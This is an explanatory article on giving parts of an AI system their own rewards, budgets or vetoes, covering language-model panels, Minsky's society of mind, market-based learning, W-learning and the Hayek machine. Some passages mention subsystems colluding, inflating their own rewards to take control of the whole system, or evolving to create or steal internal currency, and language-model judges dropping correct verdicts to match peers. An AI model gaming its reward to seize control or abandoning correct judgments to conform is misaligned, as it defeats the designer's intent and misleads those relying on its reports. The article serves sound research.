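# Giving AI subsystems their own rewards, budgets or vetoes

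## What it means to give a subsystem a stake

One AI system can represent many viewpoints. A developer can run several copies of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and tell one to propose a plan, another to criticise it and another to speak for the people it affects. The developer then combines their outputs into a single decision. This is common and takes little effort. But a copy that neither gains nor loses from the decision, and has no power to block it, is easy to overrule and often gives way without being overruled.

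Work going back to the 1980s gives parts of an AI system something to gain or lose, along with some power over what the whole system does. The four main methods are to train each part on its own reward, give it a budget of internal currency, let it veto actions, or reward it for catching other parts' mistakes. A part with such a stake can keep raising an objection that the rest of the system would otherwise drop, but it can also collude with other parts, take control of the whole system, or pursue an aim that nobody intended.

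### Subsystems and what they receive

A subsystem is a part of an AI system that proposes, judges or carries out actions, and that a designer can reward, fund or empower separately from the rest. It may be a separate neural network with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It may be a prompted copy, which has the same weights as other copies but different written instructions at the top of its input. Or it may be a trained role, which is one of several jobs that developers train a single model to do depending on the input, such as proving a claim or looking for holes in the proof.

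A reward is a number that follows an action. Training uses it to make similar actions more likely if the number was high and less likely if it was low. The model doesn't need to want the number, or even have any information about it. For example, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a number puzzle (make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4) and rewarded only right answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and switch between perspectives in their written reasoning, though nobody had rewarded either habit directly.

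Kim and colleagues used a second model to analyse how DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese reasoning model, worked through a chemistry problem. The second model identified five perspectives, including a sceptical verifier that kept re-checking assumptions. The verifier is not a subsystem in the sense above, because one reward covers the whole chain of reasoning and the verifier gets no separate credit when it is right and the other perspectives are wrong.

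A stake is what a subsystem gains or loses depending on what the whole system does. Leverage is its power to change what the system does. A subsystem can have either without the other. A critic whose reward drops every time the system makes a mistake, but whose reports go into a file that no other part reads, has a stake but no leverage. A fixed spam filter has leverage but no stake, because it stops messages but loses nothing when it stops the wrong one.

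### How dissent disappears

A subsystem with no stake in its judgment may readily abandon it when others disagree. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven language models from seven providers to judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models voted blind, then saw one another's verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning, and voted again. Among the 291 pieces of code on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and 96.3% of the verdicts that changed moved towards the majority the models had been shown. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong panel verdict was unanimous.

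Peer pressure accounts for less of the rise in unanimity than the headline number suggests. In the control conditions, a second look at the code with no peers in view produced 79.6% of the rise, and adding the peers' verdicts without their reasoning brought the figure to 91.5%, so the peers' arguments contributed little. Most of the dissenting verdicts were weakly held. We can't tell from Shu's experiment whether a stake would have made the judges keep them, because no judge in any condition had one.

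An agent that drops an objection can still hold traces of the reasoning behind it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave four open models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and then had three scripted peers agree on a wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of the agents that had first answered correctly switched to the peers' answer. The researchers then decoded the models' internal activity into words to check whether the middle step (here, Spain) was still present in the agents that had switched. In three of the four models, it appeared 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference was only 3 points, though it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer from it.

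Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. Still, an agent that has stopped objecting can hold the information it would need to object, and nothing in the set-up rewards it for bringing that information up. The tests used trivia questions and models far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact rates may not carry over.

### Where the idea comes from

In AI, the idea of a mind as many conflicting parts owes most to Marvin Minsky. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that copied structures made of children's building blocks. They found that no single method was adequate even for this task, according to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003). Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this finding to minds in general, describing a mind as a great many simple agents, each about the size of a subroutine in a computer program and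 none of them intelligent. Singh warns against picturing these agents as little people, because an agent, unlike a person, can do only one narrow job.

Such agents can still conflict. In the book's section "Conflict", Minsky imagines a child whose agent Builder adds to a tower of blocks and whose agent Wrecker knocks towers down. If the two disagree for long about whether the tower is high enough, they weaken the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks, against its rivals Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the quarrel goes on, Play itself weakens, and Eat or Sleep might take over. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* for the book lists this as the Principle of Non-Compromise. It gives Builder and Wrecker a rudimentary stake in settling, since both lose their turn if they don't, but they lose only that. Minsky's own remedy was to have other agencies manage the conflicts. His *ONR Final Report 1988*,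 written for the US Office of Naval Research, describes specialised agencies that cannot understand one another, learn to exploit one another for their effects, and need further agencies above them to prevent conflicts over limited resources.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed replacing Minsky's managers with prices. They defined an agoric system (from *agora*, the Greek marketplace) as software that uses market mechanisms. Its foundations let components keep information, access and computing resources to themselves and transfer them by consent. In their sketch, the owners of processor time and storage charge other components for using them. Those components pass the cost on to whatever they serve, perhaps adding a profit, and the final user pays. Payment rules differ between systems, and the differences matter a good deal.

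Giving a subsystem a stake is meant to direct resources to where they do the most good. Miller and Drexler give an example with two jobs and two machines. A theorem prover has high priority but would gain only a little from the faster machine. A fluid-flow simulation has lower priority but would gain enormously from it, because that machine has special hardware attached. A scheduler that goes by priority gives the faster machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation bids so little for the slower machine that the price falls, and the theorem prover buys time on it, leaving the faster machine to the simulation. Bids carry information about how much each component needs a resource, which a priority ranking leaves out. Miller and Drexler wrote that the goal is to guide the software's choices, not to make it work harder.

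The political version of the argument is two centuries older. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison asked what would keep the branches of a government in their places once external safeguards had proved inadequate. He wanted each branch to have "a will of its own". He thought the main protection against one branch absorbing the others was to give the officials in each both leverage and a stake, or the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist.

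Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this to AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Citing Madison's essay, they argue that power must check power among artificial agents too, and that designers should deliberately build in conflict. They compare a good system of agents to a courtroom, which functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever fills them. This covers only half of Madison's argument, because he also relied on the ambition that people brought to office. A designer can't assume that AI subsystems will have such a motive and has to supply it. Evans and colleagues do want government AI systems to have explicit values such as transparency and due process, but a system can have a value written into it and still lose nothing when a decision goes against that value.

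### Four tests

These sources suggest four tests for whether a subsystem has a stake that amounts to anything.

1. Consequence: does the outcome change what the subsystem gets?
2. Persistence: does the gain or loss last beyond the decision at hand?
3. Leverage: can the subsystem change the outcome?
4. Independence: is the subsystem's interest out of reach of the rest of the system, or can the other parts redefine it at will?

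For a subsystem to have a stake, its losses must last, which is easy to overlook. A judge on Shu's panel that abandoned a correct verdict was no worse off when it started on the next piece of code. Training makes a loss last by changing the weights, and a budget does so by leaving the subsystem less to spend.

Leverage comes in degrees, and it can disappear without any change in the rules. If an odd number *k* of judges decide by majority and *s* of them vote yes, changing one vote can change the verdict only when |2*s* − *k*| = 1, which on a panel of seven means a vote of four to three. On Shu's panel, ten of the 291 pieces of code had such a vote before the discussion and two had one after the first round. None did after the second, so no judge could have changed a verdict by changing its vote alone, even though every judge still had a vote.

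The independence test comes from Madison, who wanted the pay of each branch to depend as little as possible on the others. If the legislature controls the judges' pay, he argued, their independence in everything else is "merely nominal". Miller and Drexler make the equivalent point about software. However sceptically a component is programmed to treat incoming messages, other components can bypass that scepticism if they can tamper with its contents. With a prompted copy of a language model, editing one sentence of the prompt is enough. The test covers independence from the rest of the system, not from the designer. Somebody outside always sets the component's interest, and whether a stake with that origin can produce real disagreement about values is a separate and harder question.

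### The environmentalist on the panel

Suppose a language model is instructed to argue as "the environmentalist" on a panel that decides where a road should go. It will write fluent objections, but it fails on consequence because nothing happens to the model if the road goes through the wetland. It also fails on persistence, because it has no gains or losses to carry into the next meeting, which starts from the same weights and prompt. It fails on independence because whichever component writes the prompts can turn it into a moderate environmentalist or a road-builder between meetings. Its leverage depends on the design. It has almost none if its text is one of many inputs to a summary, and a little if it casts a vote.

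*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested something close to this. Four copies of a model played an industrialist choosing whether to pollute or produce cleanly, a government choosing whether to regulate, an environmental activist choosing whether to campaign, and a citizen choosing whether to buy cheap products or support green ones. The study used 53 scenarios and varied whether the copies had a description of their role's motives and whether they could see a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favoured everyone taking the dirty option, which was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. With role descriptions, the players almost never reached that outcome, even when they could see the full table. With the table and no role descriptions, the two Qwen models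 reached it 65% to 90% of the time, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

This result doesn't establish that the environmentalist sticks to its role even when doing so doesn't pay. A single activist who campaigns regardless is enough to break the all-dirty outcome, so we can't tell from the figure which of the roles held out. More importantly, the players had no actual stake, because the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. No weights changed, no account ran down, and each game lasted one round. Describing a stake was also an unreliable way to get the behaviour that goes with having one, with or without roles. In the other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs favoured the clean outcome, removing the roles and showing the payoff table cut the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching an equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%, although a payoff-seeking player would be expected to keep reaching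 one.

An agent may not take on its assigned role at all. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built about 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs, and had them discuss topics such as water limits for farmers. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, and another 2% to 7% drifted later. Drift was more prominent in earlier work. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents playing Republicans and Democrats on GPT-3.5 moved towards the position the model took when it was assigned no party. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that an agent's attitudes shift depending on which other agents are in the debate. So the environmentalist's interest can be changed both by whatever writes the prompt and by the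 default opinions of the underlying model, which every other agent on the panel may share.

A designer could give the same role a much greater stake, though its speeches at the meeting might sound the same as before. Training a separate copy on a reward that falls with every hectare of wetland lost under the plans the panel adopts would give the outcome a lasting effect on that copy. Letting it delay a plan would give it leverage, and preventing other components from changing its reward formula would give it some independence.

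### Division of labour and ensembles

Many systems work well with several subsystems that have no stakes. The system in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) divides its work among drafting, verifying and evaluating roles and limits what information each can see, much as a company has different people approve and make payments. It completed 69% of 474 small writing and curation projects, and the successful ones took an average of 4.3 rounds between the roles. The checking comes from the division of labour and the limits on access. A verifier in such a system can influence the result but gains nothing by catching an error.

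In an ensemble, which is simpler still, several models answer the same question separately, and a vote or some other rule picks the final answer. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. There seems to be little reason to add conflict for factual questions. *POIROT* (2026) reports from earlier studies that debate does not reliably beat combining independent answers, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which the difference in accuracy disappeared once both approaches combined answers in the same way. These results mostly concern questions with a right answer, where the models share a goal but differ in their guesses. The case for stakes is stronger where parts of a system have different goals and a vote can't show which goal is right.

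Subsystems of that second sort existed well before debates between language models. In the 1990s Mark Humphrys of Dublin City University designed what he calls "Multiple Minds in the same Body", a numerical descendant of Minsky's society. Selfish behaviours with different goals compete to control a single creature, and each changes how it behaves depending on whether the body carries out its actions.

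## Subsystems with their own rewards

The most direct way to give a subsystem a stake is to train it on its own reward. An arbiter, which is a rule or component, then turns the subsystems' competing proposals into one action for the whole system. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several arbiters on a simulated house robot.

The robot moves around a grid one square at a time. It has to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. It senses the direction of the nearest dirt, person, wall or smoke, but not the distance. Its jobs often conflict because it can make only one move at a time.

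Humphrys judged the robot by a global score. The robot gained 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 point for getting in the way of the family and 0.1 for every step on which a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched, plus another 0.5 if the fire was large. Even this simple score was hard to write. Under one earlier version, the best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

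### From one learner to five

The simplest design is a single learner whose reward is the global score. Humphrys used Q-learning, a standard method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(*x*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *x*. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation.

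The house robot can be in 1.2 million situations with nine possible moves in each, so there are 10.8 million values to learn. That was too many to store or visit, so Humphrys used neural networks to approximate them. The best single learner scored 6.285 points per 100 steps, while a hand-written program with strict priorities (fires first, then people, then dirt) scored 8.612.

He then divided the work among five subsystems with simple rewards. The dirt subsystem gets 1 when the robot picks up dirt and 0 otherwise, the fire subsystem gets 1 when the robot puts out a fire, and so on. Each senses only what matters for its job, so a small table can hold everything it learns. The arbiter is a switch that takes in the full situation and learns from the global score which subsystem's action to use. This design scored 13.641.

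Most of that improvement probably comes from making the problem easier to learn, not from giving the subsystems something to gain or lose. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Humphrys notes that nothing could beat a single Q-learner that had a full table, unlimited time and a world that met the method's assumptions. The single learner did badly because it had none of these.

### The largest loss wins

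The switch needs the global score to learn whom to obey. Humphrys wanted the subsystems to settle this from their own rewards alone, and he designed a rule called W-learning for the purpose. At each step:

1. Every subsystem suggests the action it values most, together with a weight, W, for the current situation.
2. The robot carries out the suggestion with the highest weight.
3. Every other subsystem works out how much it lost because the robot didn't take its suggestion, and moves its weight towards that loss.

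The update for a losing subsystem *i* is:

Wᵢ(*x*) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(*x*) + α [Qᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − (*r*ᵢ + γ Vᵢ(*y*))]

Here *a*ᵢ is the action that subsystem *i* suggested, and Qᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) is its estimate of the total reward from that action. The action actually taken gave it the reward *r*ᵢ and led to a new situation *y*, where Vᵢ(*y*) is the most reward it can expect from then on. The discount γ (0.6 in the house robot) makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how much one experience changes the weight. The term in square brackets is the expected result minus the actual one, so W becomes a running estimate of how much the subsystem loses when another subsystem's action is taken.

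The winner's weight is not updated. Its loss is zero, so updating the weight would pull it towards zero until another subsystem overtook it, and the lead would keep changing. With the winner's weight fixed, another subsystem can take the lead only if its loss is larger than that weight, and eventually one subsystem wins the situation permanently.

In the formula, Vᵢ(*y*) assumes that the subsystem will get its way from the next step onwards, so W measures only the loss from a single decision that goes against it. For a subsystem in a permanent minority, this leaves out the losses from the decisions that follow.

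Humphrys illustrates the rule with two subsystems and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to subsystem 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Value to subsystem 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 |

If the subsystem with the highest value chooses, the robot takes action 1, because subsystem 1's 1.1 is more than subsystem 2's 0.9. The subsystems then get 1.1 between them. If the subsystem with the most to lose chooses, the robot takes action 2, because subsystem 2 would lose 0.9 from action 1, while subsystem 1 would lose only 0.1 from the small detour in action 2. The subsystems then get 1.9 between them, and subsystem 2 gets nearly all the reward it could have had.

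### What the arbiters scored

For these tests, Humphrys added three more subsystems, which headed for open space, followed walls and identified people.

| Arbiter | Search for the best reward sizes | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (single learner) | No | 6.285 |
| None (hand-written priorities) | No | 8.612 |
| Switch trained on the global score | No | 13.641 |
| W-learning | Yes | 13.446 |
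| W-learning, weights based on the full situation | Yes | 14.871 |
| Highest value wins | Yes | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Yes | 18.212 |

Basic W-learning did slightly worse than the switch, though it stored only 1,600 numbers compared with the switch's 9.6 million. It also did worse than the cruder rule that the highest value wins. Humphrys gives two reasons. The first is that the house contains few conflicts like the one in his example. Every subsystem is trying to move towards or away from something, so two moves that are almost equally good for one subsystem usually point in similar directions and are almost equally good for the others too.

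The other reason is that each subsystem based its weight only on what it could sense. When the fire subsystem detected smoke in a given direction, it used the same weight whether the dirt subsystem favored the same direction or the opposite one. Negotiated W-learning removes this problem. The robot picks a subsystem at random to lead, and each of the others looks up exactly how much it would lose from the leader's action. The one with the largest loss takes over if that loss is bigger than the leader's own, and the process repeats until no subsystem can take over. This took 2.3 rounds per move on average and never more than five.

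The largest-loss rule therefore produced both the best and the worst score among the four arbiters that worked without the switch. The most important factor seems to have been whether a subsystem could measure its loss accurately in the situation at hand. Humphrys left open whether losses or plain values are the better basis for deciding, and he tested them in only one house-cleaning world.

### Reward size is power

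The subsystems under W-learning never received the global score, but it still determined how much influence each of them had. Humphrys used it to choose the sizes of their rewards, so the rewards reflected the designer's aim. He searched for good sizes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. For each candidate set of sizes, the subsystems competed, and the algorithm then rated the resulting robot on the global score. With up to 60 candidates in each of up to 30 generations, it could try as many as 1,800 sets for each arbiter. The comparison with the switch and the single learner is therefore uneven, since neither had a search of that kind.

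The search left some subsystems with almost no influence. In the best W-learning robot, the charging subsystem's reward was 0.01, compared with 0.93 for dirt. It never needed to take control because the other subsystems took the robot past the plug often enough. It still had a stake in the robot's behavior, since it was rewarded whenever the robot reached the plug.

Humphrys proves in the thesis why reward size has this effect. If a subsystem gets *r* when something good happens and *s* otherwise, its weight against a given leader in a given situation is proportional to *r* − *s*. Doubling that difference doubles its weight without changing which action it prefers. A subsystem with rewards of 8 and 5 is therefore stronger than an otherwise identical one with rewards of 2 and 0, which is stronger than one with 10 and 9. If the wall-following subsystem's reward were 1 and all the others were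 0.001, the robot would spend all its time standing still beside a wall. A subsystem that could inflate its own rewards could take control of the whole system in this way.

If the highest value wins, a subsystem can gain influence from a reward that it gets regardless of what happens. In the house robot, adding a constant bonus of 1.1 to a subsystem's reward at every step would raise all its values by 1.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.75. Its preferences and losses would stay the same, but it would win many more decisions. Such a bonus doesn't affect W-learning, which subtracts one value from another, so the bonus cancels out.

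The right amount of power for a subsystem can also be out of proportion to the importance of its job. The global score gives five times as many points for putting out a fire as for picking up dirt, but in the best robot with negotiated W-learning, the fire subsystem's reward was 0.34 and the dirt subsystem's was 0.87. Reward size here is closer to a number of votes than to a measure of what the designer cares about, and how many votes a subsystem needs depends on which actions the other subsystems favor.

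Small changes in reward sizes can also have large effects. In an earlier experiment, which Humphrys reported in *W-learning*, a simulated forager had separate subsystems for finding food, returning to the nest and escaping predators. With rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, it collected 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps. Raising the predator reward to 0.7 cut this to 0.37. Surprisingly, lowering the food reward to 0.5 while the predator reward stayed at 0.7 brought the harvest back up to 6.67. A designer who sets reward sizes by intuition could easily get a system that behaves very differently from what they intended.

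The same forager shows that subsystems can cooperate without a common goal. The food subsystem gets a reward only for picking up food, and the robot can carry one piece at a time. Once the robot has food, the food subsystem can gain nothing more until the robot drops that piece at the nest, but the subsystem can't sense where the nest is. Its weight falls below zero, the nest subsystem takes over and brings the robot home, and the food subsystem takes control again.

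### Adding up the values

An arbiter can also let every subsystem influence every decision by adding up their values for each action and choosing the action with the highest total. Humphrys described this rule but did not test it. He expected it to serve the majority at the expense of small minorities. In his example, one of seven subsystems values two actions at 10 and 0, while each of the other six values them at 3 and 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so the arbiter chooses the second action. Under the largest-loss rule, it would choose the first action, because the first subsystem has 10 to lose and the others have 2 each.

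Humphrys argued that a gap as large as 10 probably means the subsystem can't recover if it loses this decision. Otherwise it could return to the same situation later and collect most of the reward then. Building a road through a wetland would be such a decision for a subsystem whose reward depends on the wetland. Deciding by the total gives up the first subsystem's future contributions for a small gain now.

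Protecting the biggest loser can also be a mistake, as an example from Humphrys shows. Suppose an action is worth 0.99 to each of two subsystems, 1 to a third and nothing to a fourth. The fourth could lose 1 if that action is taken, so it can win control and select its own best action, which is worth nothing to the other three. Humphrys thought this would be rare, because when one subsystem has a lot at stake, the others usually have little. The choice between the two rules depends heavily on whether that is true. It seems plausible for fires and dirt, but less so for subsystems that all depend on one scarce resource.

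Russell and Zimdars developed the adding-up rule in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. They found that it goes wrong when each subsystem uses ordinary Q-learning, as Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so each subsystem in effect assumes that it will choose all future actions, which can't be true of them all.

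Suppose a robot can walk to a fork where food lies to the left and water to the right, and it has time to reach only one. The food subsystem values the fork at 1 because it assumes the robot will turn left, and the water subsystem also values it at 1 because it assumes the robot will turn right. The arbiter adds these values to get 2, although the fork is worth only 1. It will therefore pass up a safer option that gives each subsystem 0.7, or 1.4 in total.

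The solution is for each subsystem to learn from what the whole robot actually does next, as in a method called Sarsa. If the robot turns left half the time, each subsystem learns to value the fork at one half, the total is 1, and the arbiter correctly takes the safer option. Russell and Zimdars showed that subsystems using Sarsa lead the robot to the best overall behaviour, as long as their rewards are on comparable scales.

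### Why no arbiter is neutral

One designer can easily put the rewards for a single robot on comparable scales, but rewards for unrelated goals, or from different programmers, have no common unit. In the two-action example above, multiplying all of subsystem 1's rewards by ten changes its values to 11 and 10 without changing its goal. It now stands to lose 1 instead of 0.1, while subsystem 2 still stands to lose 0.9, so subsystem 1 wins the decision.

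Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no arbiter can fully avoid this problem. They treated the subsystems as voters and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about elections. In the account that Simpkins and Isbell give, a good arbiter should meet five conditions:

- Universality: it can handle any set of subsystems.
- Unanimity: if every subsystem prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
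- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a subsystem's preference between two actions doesn't depend on whether some other action is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying a subsystem's values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single subsystem always gets its way.

With three or more possible actions, no arbiter can meet all five conditions. The arbiters that compare the subsystems' values directly (highest value, largest loss and highest total) all violate scale invariance.

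A natural response is to rescale each subsystem's values so that its worst action counts as 0 and its best as 1. But an action that nobody chooses can then affect the result. Suppose one subsystem values two actions at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1, so the actions tie. If a third action is added that the first subsystem values at −9 and the second at 0, the first subsystem's rescaled values for the original two actions become 1 and 0.9, while the second subsystem's are still 0 and 1. The first subsystem now has less influence over the choice between the original two actions, and the one the second subsystem prefers is chosen.

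Arbiters can still be useful under this argument, but somebody has to decide how much a unit of one subsystem's reward is worth in units of another's, or give up one of the other conditions. Humphrys made that decision through his genetic search. He also rejected rescaling because it would have taken away his means of making subsystems stronger or weaker.

Simpkins and Isbell chose to give up non-dictatorship. Their arbiter has its own reward and learns which subsystem to follow in each situation, much like Humphrys's switch. They tested it on a simulated rabbit with two subsystems, one for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf subsystem's rewards by ten, an arbiter that added up values settled at a lower score than before, while theirs did as well as before. Their arbiter's reward was the same formula they used to score the rabbit, which gave it an advantage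 in overall performance but doesn't explain why the change of scale had no effect on it.

Giving the arbiter its own reward protects the system from a subsystem with inflated rewards. But the size of a subsystem's potential loss then has no influence on which subsystem controls the robot, whereas under W-learning a subsystem with a lot to lose can force the robot to change course. The arbiter selects a subsystem only when doing so serves the arbiter's goal, which the designer wrote.

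### Multiple selves

More recent work has tested whether separate rewards help a system learn. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated a creature with four bodily needs. It lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The level for each need started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, and the creature had to bring all four levels to 5 and keep them there. It had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

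They compared two designs, each with about 1.09 million adjustable weights. In the first, one network got a reward for reducing a combined measure of how far the four levels were from their targets. In the second, four networks each got a reward for bringing one level closer to its target, and the arbiter added up their values. All four networks received the same input, which covered the surroundings and all four levels.

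The design with four subsystems needed almost no random exploration. Learners of this kind usually start with random moves so that they don't settle on a poor strategy too early. The single network did better the longer this random phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four subsystems matched or beat the best single networks even though only 1% of their moves were random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the subsystems produced the exploration, because when the subsystem for one need takes the creature to its resource, the other three are exposed to places they would never have chosen to visit.

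The four-subsystem design also handled a sudden change better than the single network. Halfway through the creature's life, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20. The four-subsystem design kept the other three levels near their targets, while the single network failed to keep them steady and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this second result may come from the formula for the combined reward. The single network's measure was the square root of the sum of the four gaps, each raised to the fourth power. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, so it adds 50,625 to that sum. If the other three gaps are 1, the reward for narrowing one of them to 0.9 is over a hundred times smaller than it would be if the fourth gap were also 1. Each of the four subsystems had its own measure, so a stuck level had no effect on the rewards of the others. This is an advantage of separate rewards,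 but a single network with a simple sum of the four separate measures would have had it too.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found the same two advantages in various environments, and found that the modular design kept working well as the number of conflicting needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of research on bodily needs and learning, describes these subsystems as competing when the creature selects an action.

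The competition in the 2022 experiment was mild. All four rewards used the same formula and the same target, so there was no need to compare unrelated rewards. The arbiter also added up values from ordinary Q-learning, a combination Russell and Zimdars had warned about. This may have done little harm because the discount factor was 0.5, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted.

### Switching off a reward

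All of these experiments used small simulated worlds, and their subsystems could score every available move. Developers can also give language models separate rewards, for instance by rewarding two debaters for persuading a judge of opposite answers.

Keeping rewards separate also lets a designer control which learned values a system uses in its decisions. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), a system learns a separate value for each of several behaviours, and these values might come from separate parts of its reward. The user can then hide some of them when the system makes decisions, during or after training, to steer it away from behaviour it has already learned. A concern with its own reward is easy to identify and protect, but just as easy to remove.

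## Subsystems with their own budgets

A reward changes what a subsystem tends to do but gives it nothing to save. On Humphrys's house robot, winning one decision made a subsystem no stronger in the next, and the charging subsystem could lose almost every decision and still stay on the robot indefinitely. A budget, by contrast, is a store of internal currency that a subsystem earns when its work proves useful and spends on chances to act. Savings from one task can help it keep control in later ones, but if it keeps spending more than it earns, it runs out and the system removes it.

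Budgets also deal with delayed rewards. Many tasks produce a reward only at the end, after several subsystems have done part of the work. If the reward goes to whichever subsystem acted last, the one that made the plan gets nothing. The usual solution is to have the subsystems pay one another.

### The bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland introduced payments of this kind in the 1980s with the bucket brigade algorithm. His subsystems were if-then rules that read and posted short strings of 0s and 1s on a shared list. A rule with the condition 1_0, for instance, responded to both 100 and 110. Each rule had a "strength", which served as its budget. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe the cycle:

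1. Every rule whose condition matches a message on the list makes a bid based on its strength.
2. The highest bidders post their own messages for the next cycle. Some messages cause an action, such as moving a robot one step.
3. The winners pay their bids to the rules that set up the conditions for them in the previous cycle.
4. If the action was useful, an outside critic adds to the strength of the rules that are active at that moment.

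The first time a chain of rules succeeds, the critic pays only the rules at the end of it. Those rules can then bid more, so the rules before them earn more the next time, and over many repetitions the reward reaches the start of the chain. Rules that go bankrupt are replaced by new ones with some starting money.

The critic is the system's external funder, the party that adds currency from outside and so defines success. A chain of rules that never produces anything the critic pays for should eventually go broke, but only if currency can't come from anywhere else. Holland's system didn't guarantee that. Kwee and colleagues point out that it had no law of conservation, so money could appear from nothing and cause inflation. Jürgen Schmidhuber added such a law in 1987, but his subsystems could still take money from one another and use it in ways that didn't help the whole system.

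### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to close the remaining loopholes with the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate knowledge no central planner could collect. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum found that the price of a turn came to estimate the future reward from using a given subsystem. Selling each turn to the highest bidder therefore selected the subsystem with the highest expected reward, and a newcomer could enter only if its expected reward was higher than that of its direct competitors.

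Baum published a fuller version in 1999 and another with Igor Durdanovic in 2000. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, quotes the later rules at length:

- Each subsystem simulates its own move, estimates how valuable the result would be, and bids that amount or its entire wealth, whichever is less.
- The highest bidder pays the winner of the previous auction, makes its move, and collects any reward along with the winning bid in the next auction.
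- A subsystem with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and takes a share of the copy's profits, typically a tenth.
- Every subsystem pays a tax on the computation it uses.
- The system removes a subsystem whose wealth falls below its starting capital, and returns what is left to its creator.

Under these rules, some subsystem always owns the right to act, every sale is voluntary, and whatever one subsystem pays, another receives. Baum and Durdanovic argued that this aligns each subsystem's profit with the success of the whole system. Subsystems that accept losing deals go broke. If the others all refuse such deals, a new subsystem can't profit at their expense, so it can make money only by increasing the total that comes in from outside.

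Conservation matters most for long chains. If a tenth of every payment disappeared, the first subsystem in a chain of ten could receive at most 39 out of a final reward of 100, and the first in a chain of thirty less than 5. The subsystems that do the early work would go bankrupt even though the task succeeded. Baum expected that if subsystems could create or steal currency, they would evolve to do so, because it would be much easier than solving the task.

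The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine has to copy the first stack onto the second by moving blocks one at a time among the other three. It evolved a population of a thousand or more subsystems, which fell into three types without anyone assigning the roles. A few "cleaners" cleared wrong blocks off the second stack. Hundreds of "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks. "Closers" declared the puzzle finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so a cleaner could win early on, when all the bids were low, and a stacker usually won once the wrong blocks were gone.

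This worked well partly because the researchers supplied a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the machine could evolve a rough substitute, but it solved only puzzles about a quarter of the size.

Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results. Given five good ready-made subsystems, their version built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. Allowing those five to produce children slowed progress considerably, even with mutation switched off, probably because the newcomers always won their auctions and disrupted subsystems that already worked well together. When the system had to find its own subsystems, it typically stopped improving at stacks of five blocks. They concluded that keeping such an economy stable was still partly an art.

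### When honest bidding pays

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) knew of no proof that any of these bidding schemes produced the best behaviour for the whole system. They proved such a result for a different auction, the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single Vickrey auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

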